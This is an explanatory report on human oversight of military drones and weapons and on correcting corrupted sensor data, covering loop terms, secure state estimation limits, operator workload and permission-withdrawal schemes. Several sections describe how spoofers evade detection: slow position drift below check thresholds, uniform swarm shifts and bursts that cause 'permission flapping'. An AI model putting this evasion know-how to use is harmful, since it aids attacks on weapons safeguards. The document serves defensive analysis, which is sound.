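# Human operators in military autonomous systems and the correction of corrupted data

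## Where people can sit in the decision chain, and how its data is corrupted

Military autonomous systems are drones, uncrewed ships, ground vehicles and air defences that perform some of their tasks without human input. They all act on data, such as camera images, radar returns, satellite positions, radio messages and lists of known targets. Enemies have strong reasons to falsify that data, and some of it goes wrong without enemy interference. Armed forces keep people involved partly because a person may notice and correct an error before a weapon strikes the wrong thing. Where that person should sit is an open question. Options include a seat on board, a dugout a few kilometres from the target and an operations centre on another continent. The person may oversee one platform (a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or launcher that carries sensors or weapons) or several dozen.

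Correcting bad data is only one of the jobs people do in automated systems. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a list of nine by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. A human may be there to correct errors, to stop the system in an emergency, to take the blame, to slow things down, or merely to preserve a job. A position in the decision chain that suits one of these purposes may be a poor one for another.

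### One mission, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary mission, an army sends a drone with a small missile to find a mobile rocket launcher and wants people to take part in the decision to fire.

People do much of their work before takeoff. Political leaders, commanders and lawyers write the rules on what counts as hostile and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Engineers choose the images used to train the recognition software to identify a launcher. A planner draws the search area on a map, sets a time limit and decides whether the drone circles, goes home or carries on if it loses contact. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describe human control as a process that involves a chain of actors and often begins long before the attack.

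Once airborne, the drone works out its position from satellites and from inertial sensors, which measure its accelerations and turns, and it sends video home by radio. The software marks a shape at the edge of a wood as a probable launcher. A person may now choose the target or confirm the machine's choice. Large forces divide this step among several authorities. *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, an essay by Palmer, a US Air Force lieutenant, describes the American doctrine for defence against aircraft, in which one authority identifies the object, another commits a weapon against it and another permits the engagement. While the missile is in flight, an operator may watch the picture and, with some weapons, has a last chance to abort.

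People in these positions can deal with false data in very different ways. The planner can rule out a whole class of mistakes, for instance by keeping the search area well away from a town, but cannot correct a satellite position that goes wrong two hours later. The operator at the abort switch has the latest picture but only a few seconds to act, and often no information except what the drone sends. Diplomats have argued over both ends of this chain. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reject the "wider loop" view, associated with the Netherlands, that commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. They consider it too permissive. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), most participants in the debate agree that control should amount to more than a last-moment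 chance to abort.

Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control should start from military targeting practice, because the right relation between human and machine depends on that context. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, chart the decisions made at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and show how they may influence one another. Errors can also pass between these levels. A wrong coordinate that enters the system at a headquarters reaches the drone crew with nothing to show that it is wrong.

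### The loop terms and the older scales

The usual terms for a person's role refer to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot take a given action, such as firing, until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene during the action.

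DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces the idea to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch applied the threefold version to weapons. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, adds that the terms mean nothing until one names the task, a condition that writers often drop. The drone in the example keeps itself level with nobody able to intervene, follows its route under supervision and needs permission to shoot, all within the same minute.

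The numbered scales are nearly as old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which are difficult to control directly by hand because the water is murky and signals are delayed. They used the concept of *supervisory control*, in which one person sets goals for one or more automated systems, monitors them and steps in when needed. At level 1 of their ten-level scale, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it informs the human in time for the human to stop it. At level 10 the computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell anyone. Level 5 corresponds roughly to having a human in the loop, and level 6 to having a human on the loop.

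Engineers and procurement offices later turned such scales into development plans, with each new vehicle meant to climb a level. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Pentagon's scientific advisers on the Defense Science Board, reviewed many of these studies and found them unhelpful to designers. The board interpreted Sheridan's levels as a way to describe how human and computer are interacting at a given moment of a mission. A mission contains many functions, some running at the same time, and each can pass from human to computer and back. A single number for the whole vehicle doesn't show these handovers. Palmer's essay proposes one such handover, in which a commander facing a mass drone raid would switch an entire theatre's air defences from human in the loop to human on the loop during the fight, by voice if necessary.

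A single number for autonomy also combines different properties. Scharre separates the relation between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it automates. A landmine and a toaster are both simple devices that run without supervision once activated, but they need different regulation because they automate different kinds of decision.

DiNapoli goes further and objects to the loop terms themselves, because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The disagreement is wider for weapons. The former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, while the jurist James Baker holds that some human is always in it, because humans write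 the code and choose to deploy the machine. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the terms and require "meaningful human control" over targeting. Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, already avoids the loop terms. This is a strong case against using the loop as a legal standard, but the terms are still useful as description if the action is specified.

### Authority, location and number

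Neither the scales nor the loop terms specify where the person is or how many machines the person has to watch. A crewed vehicle is not necessarily under human control, and a remote operator may do more than watch, though discussion tends to assume otherwise. It is safer to ask separately what the person can approve, change or stop, where the person is, and how many machines the person supervises. The following cases, drawn from DiNapoli and Palmer, show how little the answer to one question can reveal about the others.

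| Person | Location | Authority in practice | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | On board | Full on paper; lost when steering passed to another station on the bridge | One ship |
| Operator of a C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds | At the defended site | Approves the target, within a very short window | The guns of one site |
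| US air component commander | Distant operations centre | Can grant or refuse permission to engage | Forces across a theatre |

The *McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls allowed steering to move between stations, and in the minutes before the collision the crew were confused about which station had control, even though they were operating the ship directly. The C-RAM operator is formally in the loop, but a former operator described pressing a button to authorise the weapon to track and destroy a projectile, with barely enough time for a person to react. Some critics therefore count such operators as out of the loop.

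The distant commander has real authority, and Palmer's argument shows that the number of decisions threatens it. The arrangement works against one intruding drone, but several drones in different parts of the theatre would overwhelm the people who must identify them and permit each engagement. Moving the commander closer would not reduce the number of decisions.

Operators also differ in how many platforms they control as well as where they sit, so "crewed" and "remote" don't describe every arrangement. A remote pilot may fly one small drone by video, or a distant supervisor may oversee a group. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed wingmen that take direction from a pilot in a nearby fighter, which would put a supervisor of several platforms in the fight. Having a human supervise a group is therefore a different proposal from putting a human on every platform, and evidence for one does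 not automatically apply to the other.

### How the data goes wrong

Corrupted data is data that no longer matches the world, whether through enemy action, malfunction or human error. According to Spazian and colleagues, the most common faults are incomplete, low-quality or false data, and data unlike what the developers used to build the system. The cause also matters to the person who has to correct the data, because it affects what traces the corruption leaves.

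*Jamming* drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver loses it. A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by measuring a range to each satellite, r = d + cδ, where d is the true distance, c the speed of light and δ the error in the receiver's own clock. The three position coordinates and the clock error are all unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Jamming removes these measurements and the receiver loses its position, which is at least easy to notice. Jamming the control link cuts off the operator's view of the situation and power to intervene, so a person who was on the loop may suddenly be out of it.

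*Spoofing* sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The receiver still calculates a position, but it is wrong, and the operator's map may look normal. In *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks*, a survey of research on civilian drones, Betti Sorbelli, Conti and colleagues (2020) report a trial in which false satellite signals drew three commercial models off course. They thought redundancy was the best defence, for example a camera that lets the drone compare its view of the ground with its supposed position. Such a camera is an *independent channel*, a source of information that the same attack or fault does not affect. Inertial sensors can serve as another, but checks at single moments detect only large disagreements, so researchers have proposed adding up the small differences over a longer period.

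A pilot who steers by eyesight or by a video screen does not depend on satellite positions. The weak point is then the link between controller and drone, for which Betti Sorbelli and colleagues found almost no published defences. Their survey covers small civilian drones as they were around 2020, so it is not a reliable guide to military vulnerability, but steering manually still generally replaces dependence on satellite positions with dependence on the link.

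*Decoys and sensor deception* leave the signal intact but falsify what it appears to show. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which recognition software identified an apple as an iPod because it had a paper label with "iPod" written on it. A person glancing at the raw image would have caught the error. But armies developed camouflage and dummy vehicles to fool human eyes, so adding a human viewer may add nothing against them unless the viewer knows something the picture doesn't show.

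*Intrusion* into networks or software can alter data at any stage of the data chain, which Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, divides into creation, collection, organisation and use. An intruder may insert a false command or change a map or target file, sometimes before the mission begins. Intrusion makes human correction harder because it can affect the display as well as the machine, and two screens fed from the same altered file will show the same error.

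*Honest error* can occur without enemy action. It includes mistyped coordinates and failed sensors, but the hardest cases arise when machines work as designed in conditions their designers never sampled. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a UNIDIR report on data faults in military autonomous systems, examines these cases. It argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects is complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. It also argues that war is so harsh, changeable and full of deception that it will always produce more variety than any test sample. Some failures are therefore certain to happen, though nobody can say in advance which, and these are the "known unknowns" of the title.

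If testing has shown that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can look out for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no test ever produced that error, soldiers have no reason to suspect it until the shooting is over. Both examples come from Popular Science's account of the report, which also includes Holland Michel's own example. In it, a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as almost empty of civilians, and the troops who act on the rating have no sign that it is faulty and no time to check.

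These cases are hypothetical, and Holland Michel does not show how common such failures are. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, gives some figures for driverless cars. She attributes about half of their crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and was hit from behind. Another third followed unexpected actions by other road users. Missed detections made up 10 per cent and planning mistakes 7 per cent, and designers had anticipated only these last two groups, which closely fits the argument of *Known Unknowns*. However, false detections may not explain the whole half, because Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions, which make up about 30 per cent of crashes among human drivers anyway. The cars also had no enemy trying to mislead them.

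### Correction, proximity and the claim to test

Correction has three steps: noticing that data is wrong, working out what is wrong, and returning to safe operation. If a drone's camera view does not match its position on the map, the operator has to notice the mismatch, decide whether the satellite receiver, the camera or the map is at fault, and then do something safe, such as holding fire and flying the drone home on inertial sensors.

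A person can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The *McCain*'s crew knew that they had a steering problem and tried to regain control, but they lost crucial minutes because they were confused about which station had the steering. Jamming is often easy to notice but hard to remedy, since the remedy may need the jammed link. Spoofing tends to be harder to notice, but once the crew know that the position is false, they can stop using it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence, can keep a person anywhere in the decision chain from noticing the problem.

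Nearness to the battlefield sounds like an obvious help, but *proximity* has four meanings, and they do not always go together.

- Short distance puts a person close to the platform or the target, with or without a window to look through.
- A direct view lets the person see the scene without the drone's sensors in between, which makes it an independent channel against spoofing and many sensor faults.
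- Local knowledge is familiarity with the place and its people. It helps with the empty-looking village that is not empty, and an analyst who has watched the same valley for months may have it from thousands of kilometres away.
- A short radio link generally gives a stronger signal, and so makes the operator harder to cut off.

A drone pilot wearing video goggles in a cellar near the front works at short distance over a short link and may know the area, but has no direct view. A fighter pilot overhead has a direct view, but may be too high and fast to tell a launcher from a lorry, and may navigate by the same satellites as the drone. Being close also has disadvantages. A jammer or spoofer that covers the drone may also cover the nearby operator's equipment, giving both the same error, and people under fire have other demands on their attention.

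Remote correction is already routine in civilian life. Cummings reports that every company with driverless cars on the road relies on remote staff to interpret the scene for the car or take over the driving. She gives no figures for how often they catch a mistake, and she doubts the arrangement would work for weapons, which move too fast for meaningful oversight.

People nearer the fight may catch false data better, but this needs testing. The claim is plausible where being nearer gives them a direct view or a short data link, and less plausible for distance alone. A fair test has to separate the effect of location from the effects of authority and the number of platforms each person supervises. An onboard crew usually looks after one platform, while a remote supervisor may have many, so a crew that catches more errors may do so because it has less to watch.

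## Theory: when a person can correct what a machine gets wrong

If an operator's only source is a map fed by a spoofed satellite receiver, the drone appears to be on its planned route, and even a skilled or senior operator has no reason to intervene. To catch the error, the operator needs an independent source, such as raw video to compare with a printed map, a call from a patrol that can hear the engine, or a memory of the terrain. Some independent sources exist only close to the battlefield, but video, voice reports and memory also work at a desk on another continent. In theory, then, having an independent source matters more than distance, and being close helps to the extent that it provides one.

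Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves a version of this argument for mobile phone networks in which a software monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler, verified one when the network nears an unsafe state. The proof constructs two histories, one safe and one unsafe. An attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make both histories produce exactly the same readings. Any rule that uses only those readings must respond to both in the same way, so it will either interrupt a safe system or miss an unsafe one, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power. The theorem is about software, but an operator who sees only the same readings faces the same problem, and experience helps only if it includes facts that are not in the readings.

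An attacker may not need to forge any data. Al-Eryani points out that a phone can accurately report a bad radio condition that its owner created on purpose, and the message will pass every security check. Similarly, a sensor can accurately record a dummy rocket launcher that an enemy set up as a decoy.

How much a second check is worth depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first check. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that a machine check misses 10% of attacks and a person misses 20%. The chance that both miss is

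P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed).

If their errors are independent, the last term stays at 20% and both miss 2% of attacks. If the person reads the same corrupted display and misses everything the machine misses, the last term is 100%. Both then miss 10%, which is no better than the machine alone. The person's own score is 20% in either case, so testing operators by themselves cannot show what they add to the machine. (The sum also assumes that a warning from either one is enough to stop the strike. An operator who dismisses correct machine warnings would make the result worse.)

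*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person can use strategies that guarantee an improvement when the machine's errors are negatively correlated with their own, meaning that each tends to do well where the other does badly. In the illustration, the joint miss rate could then fall to zero. Byun and Wilder looked for this pattern in forecasting benchmarks, where no enemy chooses the inputs.

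People also misjudge how much their information overlaps with the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats partly shared information as if it were separate, and so counts the same evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate and the machine is weak, the person in the model decides better without the machine's advice. A drone operator could make this mistake by treating a map position and a green "navigation normal" light as separate evidence when both depend on one satellite receiver. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that people with extra information could in principle improve on the machine, but that in many studies the human-machine team did worse than the machine alone.

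### The dispute over last-moment override

Michael Santoro (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but any particular white van may be harmless or full of explosives. Supporters of human control usually argue that soldiers can read the context, including how the van moves and how close it is to known threats. Santoro replies that cues regular enough to guide a soldier could in principle go into a model. If the situation is too novel for the model, he sees no reason to expect one operator under extreme time pressure to do better. He wants people to settle the balance between missed threats and wrongful strikes before deployment. During operations, they would watch for signs of general failure, such as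 a drift in the pattern of engagements, without intervening in individual decisions.

This is convincing for the operator Santoro describes, who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". However, a cue that could go into a model may not be in the system the army fields. The white van case also involves weak signals rather than the false ones a spoofer sends. Careful choices about acceptable error do not protect against false inputs, because the system will still apply the correct rule, but to the wrong van. An operator also does not always need to understand a novel situation better than the model does. It may be enough to see that the road bends left in the video but right on the map.

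Three sources take the opposite view. Defense Daily's *Human Judgment Is the Artificial Intelligence Edge* argues that experienced officers can recognise when a situation does not fit the model. A University of Edinburgh research project (2025) with the defence company Leonardo assumes that experienced people know when a system is going wrong and compensate for it. The project aims to build that intuition into algorithms, which is close to what Santoro recommends. *Losing the Loop* (2026), an essay series from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, assigns speed and scale to the machine, and context, judgment and accountability to people. It identifies passive oversight as the danger. None of the three measures how often people notice such failures.

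*Losing the Loop* also describes how an operator can lose an independent channel without anyone deciding to remove it. As software takes over ranking and filtering the data, people see less of it before they begin to judge. An operator who once watched raw video may now receive a list of probable targets instead, and lose the chance to notice the misplaced road.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Whether an operator can correct a machine's error depends on what the operator can perceive that the machine cannot, and on whether there is time to use it. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds is enough to glance at a second source that is already on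 the screen, but the time requirement would not provide that source.

### How many sources it takes

Two position sources can reveal an error without showing which of them is wrong. If the satellite receiver places a drone east of a river and the camera places it west, the crew can notice the error, in the terms of the previous section, but cannot yet diagnose it. If a third source agrees with the camera, they can conclude that the satellite position is wrong, provided that only one of the three sources is false.

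*On Redundant Observability* (2018) states that if the remaining sensors still determine a system's state after the loss of any 2q sensors, the system can detect up to 2q false sensors but correct only q. For example, if three sources each give a full position, any one of them is enough to determine it, so the system can detect two false sources and correct one.

The best-known result on the limits of correction comes from Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. Their field, secure state estimation, asks when a computer can recover a system's true state from sensors that an enemy has partly corrupted. They model the system as

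x(t+1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the true state, such as position and speed, and A describes how it changes from one moment to the next. C describes what each of p sensors measures, y is the set of readings, and e is the attack, which is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a computer can correct every attack on q sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, an attacker can corrupt half of those so that the readings fit both states equally well. The number of correctable sensors is therefore always less than half the total. For almost all systems of this kind, it is the largest whole number below half, such as one of three sensors, two of five or four of ten.

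The bound holds only if the computer knows how the system moves, the motion is linear, and the readings contain no random noise. The attacker must also keep to the same set of sensors throughout, though the defender need not know which ones. Fawzi and colleagues justify assuming a fixed set by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than the calculation. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) extends the result to some nonlinear systems, again provided that there are more than twice as many sensors as compromised ones. Noisy sensors can agree only within some tolerance, and a small enough attack can stay within it.

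A majority of accurate sensors is not enough either. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of which give false readings. Sensors 2 and 3 fit one state, sensors 4 and 5 fit another, and sensor 1 would give the same reading in both. Either pair could be the false one, and the data cannot show which. In a drone, sensor 1 might be an altimeter, which can read correctly without showing which side of a river the drone is on.

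*Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, restates the half-of-sensors limit and warns that the conditions take a lot of computation to check. In Fawzi and colleagues' method, the number of cases can reach 2^p for p sensors, which is 32 for five sensors and about a million for twenty. The survey also explains that adding sensors does not solve the problem by itself, because each new sensor adds a reading that could be false.

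The bound applies to the number of corrupted sensors, and a single attack may corrupt several. If one antenna breaks on a drone with three satellite receivers, the other two receivers still work. But a spoofer's false signal reaches all three, so they count as only one source against spoofing.

The same error can affect a whole group of drones. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, examine drones that check their satellite positions against the measured distances between them. If a spoofer shifts every reported position by the same amount, the distances between those positions still match the measurements, so the check misses the attack. In simulation, a published detector of this type flagged the attack 1.7% of the time, below its false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding an outside reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, restored detection. With such references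 on some of the drones, the method also located the others with a median error of 0.39 metres, after the false signal had shifted their reported positions by about 10 metres. But the references also had to fail independently. When 10% of them failed together, detection fell from 100% to 17%. Park and Yoo used no real drones or radio equipment, and a perfectly uniform shift of a large swarm is an idealised attack.

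The half-of-sensors limit assumes that the defender does not know which sensors are honest. If the defender knows in advance that the enemy cannot alter certain channels, and those channels alone determine the state, the defender can recover the state even if every other channel is false. In Al-Eryani's phone network, three trusted counters raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six.

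The strongest theoretical argument for a person with a direct view is that they provide a third source when the satellite receiver and the camera disagree. Somebody who can see the river can tell which of the two is wrong. If an enemy can't plausibly alter the view, that person may be right however many instruments disagree. A remote operator watching the drone's camera doesn't add a third source, because the camera is already one of the two. The operator may still interpret the picture better than the software does, but a false picture misleads both. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) observes that removing the pilot leaves all observation to the sensors, and that an enemy could mislead a navigation camera by changing the texture of the ground below it.

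### Testing a position against predicted motion

A computer can run part of this comparison by itself. It knows where the drone was a moment ago and what commands it has carried out since, so it can predict where the next satellite fix should fall. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, set out one version of the test:

1. The computer predicts the present position from the previous estimate and the commands.
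2. It subtracts the prediction from the satellite fix.
3. It squares the difference and divides it by the variance that ordinary errors would produce.
4. It adds the score to a running total in which older scores gradually lose weight.
5. If the total passes a threshold, it stops using the satellite fixes and navigates on inertial sensors.

Suppose the prediction and the fix normally differ by about 3 metres to the side. A fix 12 metres to the side of the prediction scores (12/3)² = 16. For a single reading, a threshold of about 3.8 would wrongly reject one good fix in twenty. The 12-metre fix fails because its score is far above that threshold. A fix 3 metres to the side scores 1 and passes.

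A patient spoofer can exploit this tolerance. The computer blends each accepted fix into the estimate from which it makes its next prediction, so a series of small errors can gradually pull the prediction away from the true position. Park and Yoo found that the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm while the false position drifted at between 2 and 20 centimetres a second. A purpose-built monitor, which analysed the same kind of differences after the flight, caught the drift in all 20 runs at each speed tested, but it couldn't work out where the drones really were.

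If an outside reference also drifts, it can't reveal attacks that are slow enough. Under Park and Yoo's settings, the slowest attack their landmark-based detector could catch was about 2.7 times the reference's rate of drift, plus 1.3 centimetres a second for noise. If the reference drifted by 1 centimetre a second, a spoofer could move the swarm by more than 2 metres a minute without detection.

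Abrupt attacks are easier to notice but do damage faster. Suppose false data turns a drone flying at 50 metres a second 30 degrees off course, and nobody notices for 30 seconds. The drone travels 1,500 metres and ends 1,500 × sin 30° = 750 metres to the side of its route, which could be the distance between a launcher in a wood and the next village. The error grows by 25 metres for every second that nobody notices.

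Here the machine has an advantage if it has an independent channel. *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) describes a test in which a commercial drone used its camera and inertial sensors together to detect spoofing within 250 milliseconds. The drone in the illustration would be about 6 metres off its route by then. No person would react that quickly, at any distance. People seem better suited to deciding next which source to believe, especially when the answer depends on something that no sensor measures.

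### What distance costs, and what nearness costs

Distance adds delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. Sending the operator a picture and returning a command takes almost half a second, plus any equipment delay. Over a direct radio link of 10 kilometres, the travel time is a few hundredths of a millisecond.

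For the drone in the illustration, half a second of delay adds about 12 metres to a 750-metre error. Delay therefore matters little when the problem is a slow or unnoticed diversion. It matters much more when an operator has to abort a missile in its last two seconds or steer by hand around a moving obstacle.

Some of the delay is also avoidable. The National Guard reports that crews at bases in the United States can use an upgraded satellite link to fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American surveillance and attack drone, in real time almost anywhere in the world. Defense Advancement's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tested with Upgraded SATCOM* quotes the test manager as saying that the upgrade cuts transmission time by a factor of ten, though he gives no figure in milliseconds. He also says the link works from pole to pole. Geostationary satellites can't cover the poles, so the improvement probably comes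 at least partly from satellites in lower orbits.

Losing the link is far worse than a delay, because the drone must then rely on what the planner and the software settled beforehand. Wan and colleagues show that if the drone has also lost its satellite position and is flying on inertial sensors alone, the uncertainty in its position grows without limit. They therefore calculate an "escape time" by which the drone should leave the spoofer's range.

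A link can also carry false data, and Fawzi and colleagues treat an attack on a link as equivalent to an attack on the sensor that sends data over it. An operator who receives data from five sensors over one radio link may be able to compare them to detect a broken sensor, but an intruder in the link could falsify all five. A person on board can read the instruments over a wire and look outside, while an operator with a radio controller depends on the link even when nearby.

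The camera's narrow view is a less obvious problem. A camera with a 10-degree field of view, looking straight down from 3,000 metres, covers a strip about 525 metres wide. If the drone is 750 metres from where the map places it, the bridge or crossroads that would reveal the error may be outside the picture. A pilot on board can look around, at least by day and in clear weather. A remote operator can zoom out or turn the camera, but has no reason to while everything on the screen looks normal.

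Being near the fighting has other disadvantages. Santoro lists stress, fatigue and incomplete perception among the reasons to distrust a soldier's intuition, but gives no figures for their effect. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) lists monotony, boredom and long periods of stable operation among the causes of automation bias. Those conditions are more typical of a quiet control room than of a trench, so safety also has a drawback. Theory can't determine which effect is larger without measured reaction times and detection rates.

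Wherever operators work, their attention limits how many alerts they can check. Suppose each platform raises an alert every 10 minutes and each check takes 2 minutes. One platform then takes up 20% of an operator's time, and three take up 60%. Six would need 120%, or 72 minutes of checking every hour, so the backlog would grow by six alerts an hour.

Even when the operator is busy only 60% of the time, some alerts have to wait because they do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 1.5 minutes before a check begins, during which the diverted drone drifts more than 2 kilometres sideways. With four platforms, the average wait is 4 minutes. An attack is also likely to trigger several alerts together. If a jammer affects three drones at once, the operator reaches the last after 4 minutes and finishes checking it after 6.

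Danger reduces the time an operator has for checks. In this example, checking three drones takes 60% of an operator's time. A safe operator can keep up, but one who spends half the time moving, hiding or watching the sky cannot, even if both are equally good at spotting false data. Putting a person on each platform reduces the queue to one platform's alerts, but so would giving each drone its own remote operator.

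### Withdrawing and restoring a weapon's authority

If nobody can check an alert in time, the weapon can at least stop acting on doubtful data. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli (2026) distinguishes a commander's legal authority from a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input. He proposes that each permission depend on stated conditions, such as a healthy sensor, a recent position fix or a consistent target track. If a condition fails, the software would withdraw the permission immediately.

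In another article for the institute, Oktenli argues for placing this control outside the artificial intelligence it governs. Safeguards inside the system share its blind spots, so false inputs that mislead the system may also disable the safeguards. Before a serious action, the weapon would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorisation had not arrived. If an overloaded operator missed an alert, the weapon would then lose the chance to fire instead of firing without approval.

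American policy already points in this direction. Under Directive 3000.09, Oktenli reports, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set limits of time, place and conditions should end it or ask the operator for further input. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which deals with civilian drones, likewise recommends research into flight controls that change the level of autonomy when they detect possible spoofing.

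Withdrawal need not stop the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping at once can itself be dangerous, for instance when a robot is supporting a person. Similarly, a drone that cuts its engine could fall on somebody. In Oktenli's scheme, a weapon that has lost permission to fire may still navigate, observe, relay data or return home.

The operator also has to know what is happening. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat that raises its engine power to hold position while seaweed fouls its propeller. If the boat compensates without alerting the operator, the operator learns of the problem only when the engine reaches its limit and the system suddenly fails.

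One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would also let a weapon keep attacking some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors still agreed. Al-Eryani's proof implies that this reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a monitor that cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones must either block some safe actions or allow some unsafe ones.

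The loss is smallest if the monitor checks only what the decision depends on. To determine whether a drone should hold fire, it can check whether any position that fits the data would put the target inside the village, without working out the drone's exact position. Al-Eryani finds that a monitor with a narrower task of this kind can sometimes tolerate two or three false channels, where determining the full state would allow only one.

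Restoring a weapon's permission to fire is harder than withdrawing it. Wan and colleagues' controller returns to normal operation as soon as its running total falls back below the threshold that triggered the emergency. Oktenli warns that using the same threshold in both directions for a weapon leads to "permission flapping", in which authority switches on and off as the data hovers around the threshold. An enemy could cause this deliberately with short bursts of interference, which are cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. The timing of the bursts would then partly determine when the weapon may fire.

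The test for restoration should be stricter for two further reasons. First, a wrongful restoration can kill the wrong people, whereas a wrongful withdrawal usually means a missed opportunity, though a ship under missile attack may be lost. Second, the evidence is worse after an attack than before it. While the drone flies on inertial sensors, its own prediction becomes less certain, and a test that allows for this uncertainty becomes more lenient. The fix that was 12 metres out scored 16 when the normal difference was 3 metres. Once drift has raised the normal difference to 12 metres, the same error scores 1 and passes.

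Engineers use a minimum waiting time as a partial remedy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a vehicle to stabilise under its backup controller for a set period before the main one resumes. This prevents rapid switching, but a spoofer can wait until the period ends. Oktenli therefore asks for sustained good data, independent corroboration, fresh operator input or some combination, depending on the mission. A gun defending against a mass attack needs its permissions restored faster than a missile loitering near civilians does. He would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission lapses if the target track or the navigation solution changes before the shot.

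Of these conditions, fresh operator input is the easiest to write into a rule, but also the easiest to meet without any benefit. An operator who approves the restoration after looking only at the recovered map has checked the satellite receiver's data against itself. The approval counts as evidence only if the operator has also checked a source other than the receiver, such as a landmark in the raw video or a patrol that can see the target.

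## Experiments with remote operators who supervise several drones

An operator can check a drone's satellite receiver against an independent source by comparing the drone's video with its position on the map. Researchers at Duke University have measured how well people do this in a simulator, where one person supervises several drones on a map of their reported positions and can open live video from any of them. When a simulated spoofer attacks a drone, its position on the map becomes false, but the video still shows the ground it is actually flying over.

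### Comparing the camera with the map

The group published its first experiment in 2018. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main job was to count road intersections in the video whenever a drone reached a target. The group deliberately used a mediocre automatic route planner, so participants also had to steer the drones around 21 danger zones, which appeared and disappeared at random.

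Over the two sessions, each participant received 15 alerts of possible hacking, eight real and seven false. In a real attack the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off its heading, and the alert arrived 10 to 20 seconds later. The participant then opened the video, compared it with the map, and either took control of the drone and sent it home or dismissed the alert. Before deciding, participants could also steer the drone towards a distinctive place to see whether the expected view appeared.

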